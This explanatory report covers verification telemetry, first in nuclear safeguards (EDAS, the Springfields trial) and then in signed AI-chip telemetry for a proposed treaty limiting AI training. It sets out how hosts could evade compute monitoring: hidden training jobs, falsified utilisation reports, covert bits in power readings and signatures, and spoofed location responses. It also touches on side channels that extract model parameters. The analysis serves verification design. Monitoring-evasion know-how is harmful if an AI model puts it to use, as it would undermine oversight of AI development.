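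Operators may also want the results for their own work. Baldwin (2014), in *Spent Fuel NDA Project*, considers an instrument that measures spent fuel just before permanent disposal. The operator might use the readings to estimate how much heat a disposal canister will have to withstand. Baldwin thinks the IAEA could share the measurement as soon as it has the operator's declaration. The operator might learn something even without the data, because inspectors who found a discrepancy would presumably keep the fuel out of the canister.

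Instruments that the IAEA shares with Euratom need an extra security assessment before the IAEA accepts them. Baldwin advises letting only one party control such an instrument, because otherwise each party has to verify the other's commands as well as the data.

### How an operator could exploit the readings

Coram and colleagues at Sandia take a stricter view of secrecy. They treat the operator as an adversary and warn that if an adversary can even view an instrument's messages, the inspector may be less able to check declarations. The host can reply that it has to take an encrypted stream on trust. A camera that secretly records conversations and sends them along with its pictures would look much like one that sends only pictures.

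The operator already knows what happened in the room, so it learns mostly about the camera from a surveillance camera's pictures. Suppose the camera takes a picture every ten minutes, and moving a fuel container takes six. If the operator doesn't know the schedule, the camera has a 60 per cent chance of photographing the move. A single timestamped picture reveals the schedule, and the operator can then always move the container between pictures.

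The camera could instead take pictures at random moments, on average once every ten minutes. This would give it a 45 per cent chance of photographing the move, and old pictures wouldn't help the operator predict the next one. Old pictures might still reveal a dark corner, although the operator can learn much of this from where the camera points. Encryption alone doesn't hide when the camera takes pictures, because anyone watching the cable can see when a message leaves. The camera would need to send messages of fixed length at fixed times, as the seismic station does.

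A weighing scale gives the operator more to exploit. Suppose the IAEA's scale has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, and inspectors investigate any cylinder whose reading differs from the declared weight by more than 3 kilograms. The operator secretly removes 2 kilograms from each of 20 cylinders and declares their original weights. If the operator can't see the readings, there is a 97 per cent chance that inspectors will investigate at least one cylinder.

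If the operator sees each reading before it declares the weight, it can declare slightly less whenever the reading is unusually low. It then triggers no investigation and still hides about 38 of the 40 kilograms. Inspectors could catch this by averaging the differences between declared and measured weights across all the cylinders. The average would be nearly 2 kilograms, while chance alone would rarely produce more than half a kilogram.

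A constant error is more dangerous. If the scale always reads 1 kilogram too high, the operator can remove 1 kilogram from every cylinder and the readings will still match the original weights on average. The operator can discover the error by comparing past readings with readings from its own, more accurate scale. After 25 comparisons, it would know the error to within about 0.2 kilograms.

Having the operator declare first doesn't prevent this, because old readings reveal the error that will affect the next ones. The IAEA therefore notes that it may need to keep such data secret until it has recalibrated the instrument. Even before then, the inspector has the same readings and the operator's earlier, honest declarations, so it could notice that a steady difference of 1 kilogram disappeared when the thefts began.

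Coram and colleagues are right that reading the data can help a dishonest operator, but in these examples the information most useful to the operator loses its value with time. Delaying the operator's access would be enough for random pictures, and for weights if the delay lasts until recalibration. The seismic station is different because its host declares nothing for the inspector to compare with the record. The host can still study the record, even after a delay, to learn how small an explosion might go unnoticed.

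The IAEA could also use the delay to let the host check what data the instrument had sent. The encrypted messages cross the host's network, so the host can keep a copy. Once secrecy is no longer needed, the agency could hand over the old encryption key, as the newest Sandia item monitors would allow. The host could then decrypt its copy and look for anything beyond the agreed pictures or weights. As in the 1972 seismic design, the host would discover a leak only after it had happened. The instrument would need a separate key for signing records, so that the host couldn't forge them with the old encryption key.

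### A signed copy of the operator's own data

The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) largely avoids the dispute over secrecy by using measurements that the operator already has. Sandia developed it with the European Commission, which runs Euratom's inspections. A small box on the cable between the operator's instrument and computer makes a signed copy of the data for Euratom, and the operator keeps the original.

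Inspectors normally rely on instruments that are independent of the operator's, but a plant may lack the space or money for a second set. EDAS could supplement the inspectors' own measurements, according to Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Enhanced Data Authentication System*. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, describe how the box works:

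1. The instrument's cable runs through the box, and its signal wires continue unbroken to the operator's computer.
2. A receiver in the box senses the voltages on the wires and reads them as 0s and 1s.
3. An isolator passes these bits to the box's processor and lets nothing back onto the operator's wires.
4. The processor collects the bits into a packet until it reaches a set time or size.
5. It adds the time, the box's identity and the direction in which the data were travelling.
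6. It signs the packet, encrypts it and sends it to Euratom's computer.

The box copies data in both directions, because a command to an instrument can change what its response means. The box doesn't interpret the data, so Euratom's computer has to work out which bytes are a weight and which are a barcode.

The designers drew up five requirements for each side. In *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues describe ten laboratory tests, eight of which check a particular requirement.

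| Requirement | Whose | Meaning | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interfering | Operator | The box never drops, delays or changes the operator's data | Send the same data with and without the box |
| Fail-safe | Operator | A broken box doesn't affect the operator's data | Send the same data with the box on and off |
| Benign | Operator | The inspector can't send anything to the instrument | Try to send data from the box onto the operator's line |
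| Standard | Operator | The box suits the plant's existing equipment | Count this as passed if the copy is accurate and complete over a standard connection |
| Bypass | Operator | The operator can take the box out of the line at any time | Unplug both cables and join them |
| Accurate and complete | Inspector (two requirements) | The copy matches the original and includes both directions | Compare the copy with the original, byte by byte |
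| Authentic | Inspector | Nobody can alter the copy undetected | Verify the signature on every packet |
| Confidential | Inspector | Outsiders can't read the copy | Decrypt every packet |
| Meaningful | Inspector | The inspector understands the data as the operator does | None |

The other two tests ran the box for weeks or months, and at high data rates. The prototypes passed all ten tests, and the developers fixed the software bugs they found during testing. The European Commission's research centre was responsible for separate electrical safety tests, which covered short circuits, power surges and damp.

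Some of these tests were weak. Decrypting every packet shows that the right key works, but not that an outsider without it would fail. Verifying genuine signatures doesn't show that the inspector's computer would reject a forged one. A better test would also have altered some packets and tried the wrong keys.

The operator still can't read the encrypted packets, so it can't confirm that they contain only the copied data. But the encryption in this design is meant to keep out third parties, and the operator already has the measurements. The box could therefore give the operator signed, readable packets to compare with the original, and a second device could encrypt them before they left the plant. This would let the operator check the data before releasing it, without weakening the inspection.

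The inspector gives up more when the operator owns the scale, because the operator sees every reading before it makes a declaration, which the IAEA's rule prevents. The operator can also tamper with the scale, and the box will sign the false weight. EDAS can reveal a mismatch between the operator's records and its declarations, but it can't replace an instrument that the inspector controls.

### Why the box can miss a bit

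The developers found one possible error that they couldn't remove. The instrument and the box have separate clocks, and the box uses its own to decide when one bit ends and the next begins. Because the clocks drift apart, the box could occasionally misread a bit. The manufacturer of the relevant part estimated the probability at much less than 1 per cent even in the worst case, and the developers never saw the error in months of testing.

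The signature would still be valid whichever bit the box misread, but the effect of the error would depend on the bit. In the usual computer code for text, the letters P and Q differ by one bit, so a single error could turn one cylinder's barcode into another's. The digits 1 and 9 also differ by one bit, so a weight of 1,250 kilograms could become 9,250. An error in the last decimal place of the weight would hardly matter.

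Many computer connections correct errors by having the receiver ask for the data again. EDAS can't do this, because a request to the instrument would interfere with the operator's line. If the operator's computer receives a message correctly but the EDAS box misreads it, the instrument doesn't resend it. The operator's demand that EDAS not interfere therefore conflicts with the inspector's demand for a complete and accurate copy. Switching to Ethernet or USB, which have built-in error correction, wouldn't help, because the box can read the data on those connections but can't take part in the correction.

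Thomas and colleagues leave the two sides to negotiate a solution and suggest making EDAS part of a larger system that can detect and correct such errors. A check digit in each barcode would expose many of them. Two boxes on the same cable would expose more, because they would rarely misread the same bit. Neither measure requires the box to send anything to the operator's instrument.

### The trial at Springfields

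The developers then tried EDAS at Springfields, Westinghouse's nuclear fuel plant near Preston in England. They tested it at a gate where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in uranium enrichment, enter and leave. One box copied data from a barcode scanner and another copied weights. The developers planned to run the boxes for several months, with access to the equipment only during Euratom's inspections, which lasted a few days each month.

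By agreement with the operator, the second box was connected to the output of the scale's control terminal rather than directly to the scale. The terminal sent a weight only when the plant's system requested one, so Euratom would not see a cylinder that the operator put on the scale without requesting a weight. A connection closer to the scale would have closed this gap, but might have given Euratom more information than the operator wanted to share.

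Sandia National Laboratories' *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (2016) lists the trial's aims: to show that the copied data were useful, to find unexpected problems and to check that operators could accept the system. *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) lists the problems that emerged and describes a redesigned box.

| Problem in the trial version | Possible consequence | Change in the new version |
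|---|---|---|
| The clock reset when the power failed | A barcode and a weight from the same cylinder carry different times | A more accurate clock with a backup battery |
| The box couldn't detect an unplugged instrument cable | Silence could mean no cylinders or no connection | A separate warning when the cable is disconnected |
| The box ignored the unused wires in the cable | The instrument could send data past it | A warning of any activity on those wires |
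| No tamper-indicating case protected the keys | Someone could copy the signing key and forge packets | A case with sensors that trigger destruction of the key in about 50 millionths of a second |

Most of these faults would matter little if the operator were honest, but with a dishonest operator they undermined the claim that the copy was authentic and complete. The prototypes had passed laboratory tests of whether the box copied the data it received, but a dishonest operator would try to keep data from reaching the box.

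The new clock would gain or lose less than three minutes a year. The box also sent regular messages to show that it was working. The parts for one box cost about $370 in batches of ten, including $150 for the case. That is cheap compared with a second scale, but it excludes installation and the security assessments both sides might want.

*Field trial of the enhanced data authentication system (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) concluded that the system could complement the inspectors' own instruments by helping to explain anomalies and serving as a backup. For example, if an IAEA camera failed on the day a cylinder left, the operator's barcode and weight records could help inspectors reconstruct what happened, provided they had other reasons to trust those records.

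By December 2016, Sandia had filed a provisional patent application, and a safeguards equipment maker was evaluating EDAS, which Sandia hoped to license for commercial production. Sandia National Laboratories' *Enhanced Data Authentication System v. 2.0* describes the second version of the software, which followed in March 2017. It is unclear whether any inspectorate has since adopted the system for routine use.

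### What barcodes and weights reveal together

The Springfields trial also raised a problem for the host that has nothing to do with forgery. A single weight reveals little, because the inspector doesn't know whether the cylinder is full or empty, or whether it is arriving or leaving. A barcode identifies a cylinder but not its contents. Thomas and colleagues point out that a long series of both can reveal how much uranium the plant processes. These invented records show how:

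| Day | Barcode | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2,850 kg |
| 3 | B | 2,830 kg |
| 9 | A | 650 kg |
| 12 | B | 640 kg |

By themselves, the weights show two heavy objects and two light ones, and the barcodes show that two cylinders each passed the gate twice. Together, they suggest that cylinder A arrived full, stayed for eight days and left empty, so the plant used 2,200 kilograms of its contents. Cylinder B accounts for another 2,190 kilograms. If these were the only cylinders, the plant used about 400 kilograms a day.

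With a few months of records, an inspector could also estimate how many full cylinders were in the plant on a given day, and notice when production slowed. Euratom needs some of this information, since its job is to account for the uranium. A competitor could use it to estimate the plant's sales, and a supplier could learn when the plant was running short.

Thomas and colleagues note that even with encryption, an eavesdropper can tell when the instrument is operating. If the scanner and the scale each produce one packet for every cylinder, someone who sees only the encrypted traffic can count the cylinders. If that person also knows how much a full cylinder usually holds, they can roughly estimate the plant's throughput. Sending data on a fixed schedule, with dummy data when no cylinders are passing through the gate, would hide the count.

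Checking records one at a time before release would miss this kind of disclosure, because each barcode and weight is something the two sides agreed to share. The host has to consider the combined data before it agrees to the measurements. It could give several months of its past records to analysts who don't know the plant and see what they can work out. It should also give them anything the inspector could get from other sources, such as delivery schedules or satellite pictures of the cylinder yard.

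The host can then decide what to restrict. Rounding the weights to the nearest 500 kilograms would still separate full cylinders from empty ones but make the weights useless for detecting small thefts. Replacing the barcodes with new random numbers at every visit would make it harder to match arrivals with departures, but it would also prevent inspectors from following a cylinder through the plant. Euratom needs the same details that reveal the plant's throughput, so the host's main protection is to limit who receives them and how long recipients keep them.

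## Signed telemetry from AI chips

Like the fuel plant at Springfields, an AI data centre already measures much of what an inspector would want to know. Its operator monitors the power, temperature and activity of thousands of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. If two states agreed to limit AI development, each could ask the other for a signed, readable copy of these measurements, known as telemetry.

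No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100s (powerful chips from the US company NVIDIA), or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities.

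### What each measurement can support

An inspector has to confirm that the host has described its declared AI work accurately, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, divides the task in roughly this way. Telemetry helps most with detecting undeclared work in known data centres.

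| Measurement | Claim it supports | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | No declared chip has moved to a secret site | The host has chips it never declared |
| Power | The chips did no more work than the host declared | The host ran a secret job in place of a declared one |
| Utilisation (how busy a chip is) | Chips declared idle were idle | The chip reports its own utilisation, and may report it falsely |
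| Traffic between chips | The chips did not train one large model together | The host used a training method that needs less traffic |

Baker and colleagues call the main use of power readings "compute accounting". The inspector estimates the total work the chips did and subtracts the work the host declared. If the host also ran a secret job, the declared jobs look unnecessarily slow, the chips draw more power than those jobs need, or the pattern of power use looks wrong.

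Small errors in the accounts can hide a lot of work. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the inspector can account for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 are missing. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that in training, so the missing hours could supply about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is 50 times the level at which the draft agreement requires monitoring, and two such months would be enough for a banned training run. Baker and colleagues therefore think measurements from outside the chip are suited to agreements that can tolerate some undeclared work.

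Traffic distinguishes more clearly between training a large model and running one for users. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to it, while a user's question and the answer are just text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests letting a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group.

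Suppose the outside link can carry 1 megabyte, or over 150,000 words of text, each second. Sending one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at 2 bytes each, would take more than two days, and ordinary training needs many thousands of such exchanges. A signed count of the bytes crossing the link would show whether the host had kept to the limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that new methods of distributed training, which spread the work over many sites, could weaken this kind of check.

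### Who would read the data

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three rely on features inside the chip, taps on the network between chips, and external sensors that measure properties such as power.

The on-chip layer would use two existing security features. Secure boot makes a chip start only approved software, and Confidential Computing protects data from the machine's owner while the chip processes it. With these, a chip could sign a certificate stating that a particular model came from particular code and data. The inspector could check the certificate without receiving the code, the data or the model.

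A network tap would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange. Because these data could include parts of the model, the host would object to giving the inspector a signed copy, and the inspector could not trust an analysis that the host controlled. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data in a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that the inspector supplies and operates in a building whose outside communications the host controls. The host can limit how much information leaves the building. If it knows which tests the inspector will run, it can also predict some of the results and check that the output matches. If the chips encrypt their traffic, taps are useful only if the host shares the key.

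Scher and Thiergart also look for ways to disclose less. A chip could confirm its general location without giving an address. A secure processor beside the chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match. The designers of this approach call it a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG.

Under the 2025 draft agreement, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring. This monitoring would later reduce the number of inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

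Signed records that both sides can read therefore suit only the simpler measurements, such as power and byte counts. Even these can reveal something about the host's work, so the parties have to agree on how detailed the measurements should be. Model code and memory contents need something closer to the information barrier used for warheads.

### Three possible signers

The signing key could be inside the AI chip, in a separate sensor or network tap, or in a sealed enclosure around the whole server (a computer that typically holds several AI chips).

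| Signer | What the host must trust | What the inspector must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Key built in by the chip maker | That the maker added no hidden functions or messages | That the maker won't help the host forge records, and that the host can't extract the key |
| Added sensor or network tap | The joint examination of the device | The same examination, and the connection between the device and the chip |
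| Jointly inspected server enclosure | The joint examination, and the rules for opening the enclosure | The same examination, and the tamper protection between inspections |

The chip maker's nationality matters most for a built-in key. Suppose the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and both use NVIDIA chips. Chinese inspectors in America would have to trust that NVIDIA, a US company, had not helped the US government sign false records. When the inspection is in China, the host would have to trust that NVIDIA had not hidden messages in the signatures. The key would therefore favour the United States in both countries, and it would favour China if both sides used Chinese chips.

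A built-in key also depends on hardware designed mainly for speed. The chip maker Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD, according to Baker and colleagues. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate sensors avoid much of this problem because they can be simple and the parties can add them to existing chips. If one party makes the sensors, the other can dismantle a random sample, as with the radiation detectors. Each side could also build its own signing device and connect it to the same sensor, as Simmons proposed for seismic stations. But an inspector who wanted small margins of error might need a sensor for every chip, millions in all. A host could also bypass a sensor with a second power cable.

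An enclosure protects against the second cable because it covers the sensors and wiring as well as the chips. But it needs openings for power, cooling and data, and somebody has to open it when a chip breaks. Some FlexHEG designs would destroy the chip if they detected tampering. With eight H100s in a server, one false alarm could cost the host $240,000. For monitoring, erasing the signing key would be enough, and after a false alarm the host would only have to explain what happened and receive a visit from inspectors.

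If one party makes the enclosure, the other can again dismantle random copies. It can't easily do the same for the AI chips inside, which are far more complicated. The enclosure should therefore measure power and traffic with its own sensors and not rely on unchecked reports from the chip about itself. This arrangement seems the best of the three for rival states, but it is also the furthest from ready.

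### One minute of one chip

Suppose a jointly inspected enclosure holds a server with eight chips. It has a power sensor and a byte counter for each chip, and a device that signs one record per chip every minute. This invented record is 200 bytes long:

| Field | Size in bytes | Sample value | What the host compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip number | 4 | 2,107 | The agreed list of chips in this server |
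| Record number | 4 | 413 | The chip's previous record, 412 |
| Start time, in minutes since the start of 2026 | 4 | 487,440 (noon on 5 December) | The host's clock |
| Tamper and fault status | 1 | 0, meaning none | The maintenance log |
| Utilisation, as the chip reports it | 1 | 87% | The operator's own software |
| Data sent to other chips | 2 | 1,240 gigabytes | The counters on the network equipment |
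| Power in each second of the minute | 120 | 632, 655, 641 watts and so on | The server's own power meter |
| Signature | 64 | | The signing device's public key |

The host's computer holds the records from all eight chips and runs the same release check as at the seismic station, covering the signatures, the format and the fields it can predict. One meter measures power for the whole server, so the computer compares the chips' combined power readings with the meter's. If the chips average 640 watts each, or 5,120 watts together, and the meter shows 6,900, the other 1,780 watts should match the usual consumption of the fans and other parts. If everything agrees, the computer sends the records unchanged ten seconds after the minute ends.

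The inspector then compares the record with the host's declaration. If the host had declared chip 2,107 idle at noon, it would have to explain the 640-watt reading. The inspector can also compare the fields with one another. A rigged chip might report 3 per cent utilisation during a secret job, but the enclosure's own sensor would still show the power the chip was drawing.

A broken chip sends no telemetry, so the agreement also has to cover chips that stop reporting. If 1 per cent of 10,000 chips are out of service at any time, the host could claim that 100 working chips are broken and use them elsewhere. The agreement should require the host to leave broken chips in place, or store them under seal, until inspectors have counted them.

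A device could hide messages in its power readings and its signature. If it could choose the last binary digit of every power reading, it could send 60 bits a minute, or 108 megabytes a day across 10,000 chips. Rounding the readings to the nearest 16 watts would remove four binary digits from each and add a typical error of about 5 watts, less than 1 per cent of the chip's power.

A 64-byte elliptic-curve signature could carry about 31 more bytes of hidden data per record, or about 450 megabytes a day in total. The device could prevent this by signing all eight records together with a type of RSA signature that has only one valid value for any given data. This signature would take 256 bytes per server and would also reduce the average record to 168 bytes per chip. Switching later to the smallest ML-DSA signature would raise the average to about 440 bytes and again leave room for a large amount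 of hidden data.

### Fourteen million records a day

At 200 bytes a minute, 10,000 chips produce:

200 × 1,440 × 10,000 = 2.88 billion bytes a day

The telemetry amounts to 2.88 gigabytes a day, or about a terabyte a year, which fits on one hard drive. Software has to read it, because each day produces 14.4 million records, and a person reading one every second without a break would take 167 days to finish them. An ordinary computer can easily check the average of 167 records a second.

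Both sides then depend on that software. A rigged signing device could send a malformed record that exploits a bug in the host's program and switches off its checks. The records' fixed length and simple format make such bugs less likely. The host can also keep the program short enough for an expert to read in full, and can run two versions written by separate teams, releasing a record only if both versions agree.

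Even if the inspector's software wrongly flags only one record in a million as a sign of a violation, it will produce about 14 false alarms a day. The host can't dispute an alarm unless it knows the rule that triggered it, so the parties should agree on the basic tests and let the host run the same program on its own copy of the records. The inspector may also want some tests of its own that the host can't prepare for.

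People can check random samples by hand. A sample of 3,000 records has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one record in a thousand. But it would almost certainly miss a single hidden message, as would spot checks on signatures.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Parts of such a system are in commercial use. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software monitors the company's data-centre chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

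| Component | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Minute-by-minute reports of power, utilisation and faults | In use |
| Signed evidence of a chip's identity and firmware | In use on NVIDIA's newer chips |
| Location estimates based on response times | Built, but precise only to tens of kilometres |
| Signed certificates of the job a chip ran | Limited version built; comprehensive version only proposed |
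| Jointly examined power sensors and network taps for a treaty | Proposed |
| Jointly inspected, tamper-proof server enclosures | Proposed |
| Trusted clusters for two rival states | Proposed |

In Fleet Intelligence, a program called an agent runs on the customer's server and sends the measurements to NVIDIA's cloud service. By default it does so every minute, as in the sample record, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide. Once a day, it also runs an attestation, a check that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware):

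1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a key that NVIDIA's own certificates vouch for.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service.
4. The service checks the signature and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
5. It returns a pass or a fail.

Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, explain that the service also signs its result so that other software can rely on it. NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its key, supplies the reference values and judges the outcome. This suits a customer who trusts NVIDIA, but a rival state would want to do at least some of these jobs itself.

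The daily signature also covers less than a treaty would need. In NVIDIA's description, the GPU signs the evidence about its firmware and configuration, while the agent collects the power and utilisation readings and streams them to the cloud. The operator controls the server that runs the agent, so the operator could presumably change those readings before the agent sends them. The attestation could still pass, because the firmware would be genuine.

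Older chips lack even the daily check. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, attestation in Fleet Intelligence requires a Blackwell or newer chip and a system that isn't running in Confidential Computing mode. The software supports the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, but without attestation.

Customers can inspect a good deal of what the agent does. NVIDIA (2026) has published the agent's source code under an open licence, and the agent can only read measurements, not change the system's settings. According to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide, customers can have the agent write its data to local files instead of sending them. That lets a host see the format and typical contents before it connects anything. But the published code doesn't show what the chip's firmware does or how NVIDIA's servers analyse the data.

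Customers can also turn off attestation or individual measurements, reduce reporting to once a day, or disconnect the agent. These options make sense in a voluntary maintenance service, but a treaty would have to fix the settings and treat any change as a breach.

### Locating a chip by its response time

Others can estimate a chip's location even if the chip has no way to determine it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 1 millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore and would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there.

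The host can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive early. However, if the host extracts the chip's private key, it could put an ordinary computer with the key near the server to answer in the chip's place. This is why Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem. If the reply doesn't need the key, the host can substitute a computer without extracting anything.

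NVIDIA's software estimates a chip's location from server telemetry and response times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses such methods for enforcing export controls. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen, but not from one in a data centre across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. It also can't show which building a chip is in, so a treaty inspector would still need to count chips on site.

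### Chinese suspicions and American bills

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA has denied Chinese allegations of back doors, kill switches and spyware, according to *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software, which it described as optional, and repeated that its GPUs had no back doors, kill switches or hardware tracking technology.

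China can't confirm the denial by reading telemetry, because the telemetry might not reveal a back door such as a hidden switch. China would have to examine the chip and its firmware. That requires checking the chip's scanned layout against its design files, which Baker and colleagues list as a problem that still needs research.

Customers install NVIDIA's location software, Fleet Intelligence, themselves, so it doesn't need a back door. But on 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software at non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA gave no start date. A Chinese official could point out that monitoring began as a maintenance service and became a tool of US export control within a year.

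The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, aims to detect the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. It would require a way to check that exported chips have not been diverted. The options include inspections, company attestations, and signals ("pings") from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An industry association that includes NVIDIA called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements.

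In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, criticizes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March for allowing "periodic" inspections. A company that knows the date could move or borrow chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman is right that inspections should be random or at short notice, as they often are in nuclear safeguards. The committee's version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

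*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed for that step, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. If passed, it would only help US officials find chips that have left their approved locations. A treaty on AI development would also need evidence of what the chips were doing, and the host state would need a right to examine the equipment and read its output.

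## What chip telemetry reveals and how to limit it

A power sensor on an AI chip records the activity of the host's own companies and armed forces, which a foreign state would otherwise need spies to learn. A seismometer, by contrast, records waves that cross the border anyway. A rival that saw a surge of work at a military data centre could infer that an operation was coming. Competitors that see a large training run start can estimate when to expect a new model.

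Power readings can even suggest a model's size. Chips that train a model together calculate for a moment and then pause to exchange updates, and each such cycle is one training step. Suppose the readings show that 10,000 H100s take one second per step. At 40 per cent utilisation, they do about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in that second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so:

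parameters ≈ 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> / (6 × tokens per step)

A competitor who guesses 4 million tokens per step would estimate that the model has about 170 billion parameters. A guess of 2 million gives about 330 billion, and a guess of 8 million gives about 80 billion. Even that range is useful to know about a secret model.

### What researchers have inferred

The type of work a chip is doing is fairly easy to recognise. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second power traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip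 in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detected training without a probe, using nine measurements that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, read once a second. Across about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training. With 10,000 chips and a check every 30 seconds, that rate would produce about 880,000 false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to combine many checks before accusing anyone.

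Two of these nine measurements, power and temperature, can reveal a good deal about a model's design, although Rahman and Tajdari call all nine privacy-preserving because they contain no code, training data or model parameters. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40 seven times a second for two minutes while it ran various models. Their software identified the model family with 95 per cent accuracy for language models and 91 per cent for vision models. It also identified the number of layers and of attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer, with 100 per cent accuracy. However, the software had already seen other traces of the same models, so the task was closer to picking from a list of known designs than to working out an unfamiliar one.

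NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as Confidential Computing. A treaty inspector would need telemetry switched on, which conflicts with NVIDIA's advice for protecting a model.

More detailed measurements expose more than the design. *MoEcho* (2025) describes attacks on models that send each piece of text to a few specialised parts, called experts. An attacker can use performance counters to see how busy each expert is and infer personal attributes of the user. *Kraken* (2026) uses a chip's electromagnetic emissions to extract the model's parameters, which are usually the model owner's most valuable secret.

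Even encrypted traffic reveals information. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) cites Whisper Leak, an attack by McDonald and Bar Or that infers the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of data packets. Recording only the total bytes that a busy chip sends each minute, rather than individual packets, would combine many conversations into one figure.

### One power trace at three intervals

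Averaging the readings over a longer time is the obvious way to disclose less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on a whole data centre to find out how much detail an inspector needs. Its software looks for the rhythm of training steps and follows it as it speeds up or slows down, a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. The software needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

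At the other extreme, the host could report only a daily total. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used NVIDIA A100 chips to measure how much work a total can conceal.

The second column of the table shows an invented trace. In it, a chip serves users at an average of 400 watts until 2 a.m., when the host secretly trains a model on it for two hours. Each one-second training step has 0.7 seconds of calculation at 700 watts and 0.3 seconds of communication at 490 watts. The last column gives results from the studies, none of which used this trace.

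| Reporting interval | Invented readings during the hidden training | What the inspector sees | Research results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second, for comparison | 700, 574, 700, 574 watts | A one-second rhythm | Simulated: software detects training in 94% of five-minute periods |
| One second | 637, 637, 637 watts | A sudden rise in power, but no rhythm | Simulated: 32% from power alone. Measured: 98.2% accuracy with nine kinds of telemetry |
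| One minute | 637 watts, 120 times in a row | Two busy hours | Simulated: no better than chance with one reading every two seconds |
| One day | 420 watts on average, instead of 400 | A slightly busy day | Measured in short tests: total energy can conceal hidden work equal to 41% of a chip's capacity |

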